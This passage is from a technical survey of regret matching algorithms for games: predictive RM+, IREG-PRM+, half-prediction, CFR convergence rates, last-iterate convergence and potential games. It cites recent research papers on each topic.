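The first sum measures how much the player's utilities changed, and the second measures how much the player's strategy changed. In a zero-sum game with payoff matrix A, the change in the first player's utilities is A(y_t − y_{t−1}), so its length is at most a constant K times the length of the change in the opponent's strategy. When we add the two players' bounds, each player's negative term offsets the other's positive term if βK² is at most γ. The combined bound is then at most 2α, so by the gap identity the average strategies are within 2α/T of equilibrium.

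Predictive versions of the standard algorithms satisfy this bound when they choose the mixed strategies directly. For them, β equals the step size η and γ is proportional to 1/η, so the terms cancel when η is small enough. RM+ has no step size to tune. Its effective step size is one over the sum of the stored regrets, and that sum can fall in the predictive version.

Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, gave examples in which RM+ and its predictive version are unstable, which can cause the other players large regret. They proposed either restarting the algorithm or cutting off the corner of the positive orthant around the origin, so that the stored regrets can't all become small. With predictions, either change keeps the sum of the players' regrets below a constant, which gives a 1/T rate in zero-sum games. A single player's regret grows no faster than T^(1/4).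 The size of the cut-off has to be tuned to the scale of the utilities, so this version loses the scale invariance of regret matching. Farina and colleagues report that their algorithms did better than ordinary RM+ in experiments, but Zhang and colleagues argue that enforcing smoothness slows convergence in practice, because regret matching owes some of its success to its abrupt moves.

### Keeping the regret vector from shrinking

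Zhang and colleagues therefore changed how the prediction enters. Their algorithm, IREG-PRM+, keeps the length of the stored vector from ever falling. Each player starts from Q_{t−1} and the strategy x̃_t proportional to it, then does the following:

1. Compute m_t, the utility vector against the opponent's x̃_t.
2. Find the number c_t for which the positive part of Q_{t−1} + m_t − c_t is exactly as long as Q_{t−1}. Call that positive part p_t, and play x_t proportional to it.
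3. After seeing u_t, add to Q_{t−1} + m_t − c_t the correction e_t, which is u_t − m_t minus its average under x_t, and replace negative entries with 0. The result is Q_t.

The correction e_t is perpendicular to p_t because x_t is proportional to p_t. By the same argument as for regret matching, Q_t is at least as long as p_t, and so at least as long as Q_{t−1}.

In round 3 of the example, the column player's stored vector was (1, 1, 2) and the predicted utilities were (0, 0, −1). Their sum, (1, 1, 1), is too short because it must have the same length as the stored vector. With c_t = 1 − √2, it becomes (√2, √2, √2), which has the right length and still gives the uniform strategy. The prediction is exact, so the correction is 0 and the stored vector's length stays at 2.45. Under predictive RM+, it fell to 2.31.

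Zhang and colleagues explain the second step by imagining that ordinary regret matching receives the prediction in many tiny portions. Each portion moves the positive part at a right angle to its current direction, so the length of the positive part doesn't change.

When the stored regrets start at zero, the regret satisfies

external regret ≤ √(|e_1|² + … + |e_T|²) − (1/(2n)) · (the sum of |Q_{t−1}| · |x_t − x̃_t|²).

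The negative term arises because the record overstates the true regret. The record subtracts c_t from each entry of the prediction, whereas the true regret subtracts x_t · m_t. Since p_t and Q_{t−1} have the same length, x_t · m_t − c_t equals |p_t − Q_{t−1}|² divided by twice the sum of the entries of p_t. The difference is never negative and is large when the prediction moves the strategy far. In the example it is 0.08.

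Now let both players use the algorithm. The first player's correction is large only if the second player's x_t differs from x̃_t, and vice versa. Let P be the sum of all these squared differences for both players. The two regrets can't add up to less than zero, so apart from a constant for the opening rounds,

0 ≤ K√P − βP,

where K now depends on the game and β is the length of the first nonzero stored vector divided by 2n (the smaller such number if the players' differ). For large P the second term outweighs the first, so P must stay below a constant however long the game lasts. Both regrets are then bounded as well, and the equilibrium gap of the average strategies is of order 1/T. The argument needs stored vectors that never shrink, since otherwise β could fall towards zero. It doesn't need a small step size, because the positive term grows only with the square root of P.

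The constants depend on the game and can be large, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether there is a bound polynomial in the number of actions. Their algorithm evaluates the payoffs twice per round. Finding c_t takes longer than the simple operations of predictive RM+, but the time is still linear in n. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sullins and Kash have since proved the 1/T rate for a version that needs one evaluation per round because it uses the previous utility vector as its prediction.

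### Halving the prediction

Nguyen and colleagues found that a simpler change gives a rate of 1/T when players take turns. Under their *half-prediction* rule, each player plays in proportion to (Q_t + ½g_t)⁺, and the rest of predictive RM+ is unchanged. The stored vector can still shrink, but a corrected version of its squared length can't, which is enough for this rate. They also prove that one half is the only multiplier for which an alternating-play counterpart of the Syrgkanis bound holds on every bounded sequence of utilities.

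Taking turns can affect whether the current strategies converge, as well as how fast. In one matrix game, the half-prediction rule, started from uniform strategies, converges to an equilibrium when players take turns, but the gap of its current strategies stays away from zero when they update together. On 15 benchmark games, CFR with this rule beat alternating predictive CFR+ in most comparisons. No general guarantee yet exists for alternating predictive RM+, although it is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board.

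In games with more than two players, or where the players' interests aren't opposed, predictions speed up convergence to a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* changes regret matching so that it uses the latest utility vector to multiply each action's weight instead of adding it to the action's regret. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and all N players use this rule with n actions each, no player's regret exceeds 96√N(2 + ln n). For two players with three actions each, this bound is about 421. It guarantees an average regret of 0.001 after 421,000 rounds, while regret matching needs 2 million for the same guarantee. For an average regret of 0.01, regret matching needs only 20,000 rounds, compared with 42,000 for the new rule.

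### When the fast rate carries over to CFR

The argument above needs the regrets to add up to at least zero. For the separate regrets in CFR, the exact formula for the total regret provides a similar inequality. Let x̂ be an equilibrium strategy for each player. In a zero-sum game the two regrets against x̂ can't sum to less than zero, so

the sum over all information sets J of p̂(J) · (external regret at J) ≥ 0,

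where p̂(J) is the probability that the player's own equilibrium moves lead to J. If every p̂(J) is positive, the earlier argument works with these weights, and Zhang and colleagues prove that CFR with IREG-PRM+ converges at a rate of 1/T. If some p̂(J) is zero, that information set drops out of the inequality. Nothing then limits how much the strategy there moves, although it affects the utilities elsewhere.

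The condition holds whenever the game has a fully mixed equilibrium, in which players use every action with positive probability. Kuhn poker has none, because player 1 never opens with a bet when holding a 2. But in its equilibria with α below 1/3, player 1 sometimes passes with each of the three cards, so every decision can be reached and the theorem applies. The players don't need to know the weights. The constants grow as the smallest weight shrinks, and the proof doesn't cover games with no equilibrium that reaches every decision.

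### Convergence of the current strategy

All these guarantees concern average strategies. A program that uses the average has to store a second table as large as the first, so it would save memory if the current strategies converged, but they often don't. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) summarizes evidence that the current strategies of regret matching+ and its predictive version converge to a strict equilibrium, where any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff, but fail to converge in a three-by-three game with a mixed equilibrium.

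Matching pennies shows why. Let a and b be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. If each player's two stored regrets are positive and add up to s, then near the equilibrium one round of RM+ changes a to about a + ηb and b to about b − ηa, with η = 2/s. The squared distance a² + b² becomes

(a + ηb)² + (b − ηa)² = (1 + η²)(a² + b²).

The strategies therefore circle the equilibrium and move slightly farther from it each round, while their average approaches it. If the players take turns updating, a similar calculation shows that for a fixed η the strategies circle at a roughly constant distance.

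Predictions can make the spiral go inward instead of outward. Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, analyse the length-preserving algorithm with the previous utility vector as its prediction. For small η, each round multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − η², or by about 1 − 2η² when players take turns. With η = 0.1, the factors are 0.99 and 0.98, compared with 1.01 for RM+.

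The long-run convergence rate depends on η. Under plain RM+, the stored regrets can keep growing, which makes η tend to zero. Under the length-preserving algorithms, the squared length of the stored vector grows by at most |e_t|² per round, and these terms have a finite sum when both players use the algorithm. The length therefore approaches a limit, and so does η. Once η is near a suitable limit, the distance falls by a roughly constant factor per round, so convergence is linear.

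*Best-iterate* convergence is weaker than *last-iterate* convergence of the current strategy, and proving it requires no information about the limit. Since P stays below a constant, some round among the first T has squared differences of order 1/T. Zhang and colleagues prove that a player whose strategy barely responds to the prediction can gain little by switching to a best response. The best of the first T strategy pairs therefore has an equilibrium gap of order 1/√T.

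In their first paper, Li and Huang proved that the current strategies of IREG-PRM+ converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, even if the game has many equilibria. Nguyen and colleagues proved the same for their half-prediction rule with alternating updates. Neither theorem gives a convergence rate.

Li and Huang's second paper, from November 2026, gives a linear rate with one payoff evaluation per round, under three conditions:

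- The game has only one equilibrium.
- Every action outside that equilibrium earns strictly less than the equilibrium actions against the equilibrium opponent.
- The limiting step size is small enough. To compare games, they multiply it by the largest factor by which the payoff matrix can stretch a vector, after keeping only the equilibrium actions and subtracting the game's value. The product must be below 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 if players update together and below 2/3 if they take turns.

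In matching pennies, the product is the limit of η. At the best value of the product, the distance to equilibrium is multiplied by about 0.71 each round. Above the threshold, almost all strategies near the equilibrium move away from it. Li and Huang also cover games with several equilibria, provided the one the players reach meets the second condition.

A player can't choose the limiting step size, because the run determines it, and no one has proved that a run from zero regrets always ends below the threshold. Li and Huang tested 240 random games, and the step size ended below the threshold in all 163 games that had a unique mixed equilibrium and passed their numerical checks. The measured rates matched the formula. In 16 runs with alternating updates, the step size settled between the two thresholds. When Li and Huang restarted play from these positions, the strategies moved away if the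 players updated together and converged if they took turns.

The theorem covers matrix games only. In sequential games, Zhang and colleagues saw linear convergence of the current strategies in all their tests, except with discounted CFR and with the simultaneous and two-evaluation versions of predictive CFR+. No one has proved why. Li and Huang's first paper shows that, near the equilibrium of a matrix game, the squared length of the stored regrets grows each round by an amount proportional to the square of the equilibrium gap, so a program can follow its progress without computing a best response. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, this growth tracked the gap closely, with 126 and 64 times fewer best-response calculations, respectively.

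### Potential games

Outside zero-sum games, learning does not generally lead players to a Nash equilibrium, but potential games are an exception. In these games, whenever one player alone changes strategy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's utility. The simplest case is a game in which all players have the same utilities.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that RM+ gets within ε of a Nash equilibrium in such games after a number of rounds of order 1/ε⁴. Suppose players take turns, and let G_t = (x_{t+1} − x_t) · u_t be what the updating player gains by moving to the new strategy. If s_t is the sum of the entries of Q_t, then s_t G_t = Q_t · g_t. Wherever Q_t is positive, it has changed by exactly g_t, so

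2 s_t G_t = |Q_t|² − |Q_{t−1}|² + |Q_t − Q_{t−1}|².

The first difference on the right is at least |Q_t − Q_{t−1}|², so G_t is at least |Q_t − Q_{t−1}|²/s_t. The best response has the largest regret in g_t, and truncation doesn't change its entry, so |Q_t − Q_{t−1}| is at least what the player could have gained by best responding. So whenever the updating player could gain ε, the update raises the potential by at least ε²/s_t. Since the potential is bounded above and s_t grows no faster than √t, the smallest gain available to an updating player over the first T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/4).

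Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, improved the rate by keeping the term |Q_t|² − |Q_{t−1}|², which the earlier analysis had dropped. They deduce that

|Q_t| − |Q_{t−1}| ≤ √(n − 1) · G_t,

so the stored regrets can grow only when the player's update pays for it by raising the potential. If Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest potential, a player who starts from zero never has a regret above √(n − 1) · Δ, however long the game lasts. In the two-by-two coordination game, this limit is 1, while the general bound allows a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds. With s_t bounded, the number of rounds needed falls to order 1/ε².

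One difficulty is that each player's possible gain is measured when that player updates, and the others move afterwards. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana therefore also analyse a version in which players update only if they could gain more than ε. When a full cycle passes without an update, the strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game with ε = 0.01, this happens within about 14,000 cycles. Players who always update also achieve a rate of order 1/ε², but the constant depends on the run and can be large if the first positive regrets are tiny.

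Anagnostides and colleagues gave the first proof that RM+ can be exponentially faster than regret matching in the worst case. They construct two-player games with n actions per player and identical utilities in which regret matching without truncation needs on the order of n^(cn) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to get reasonably close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds even if the players start from uniform strategies or take turns updating. The cause is the delay that RM+ removes, since the player ignores the best response until its regret has risen back above zero. In these games, each such wait is longer than the last, and the players' strategies don't change in the meantime. The empirical distribution of joint play still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at the usual rate of 1/√T.

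The argument for potential games depends on players updating one at a time. When several players update at once, each may gain against the others' old strategies while the potential falls. The constant bound on regret is also proved only for players who take turns.
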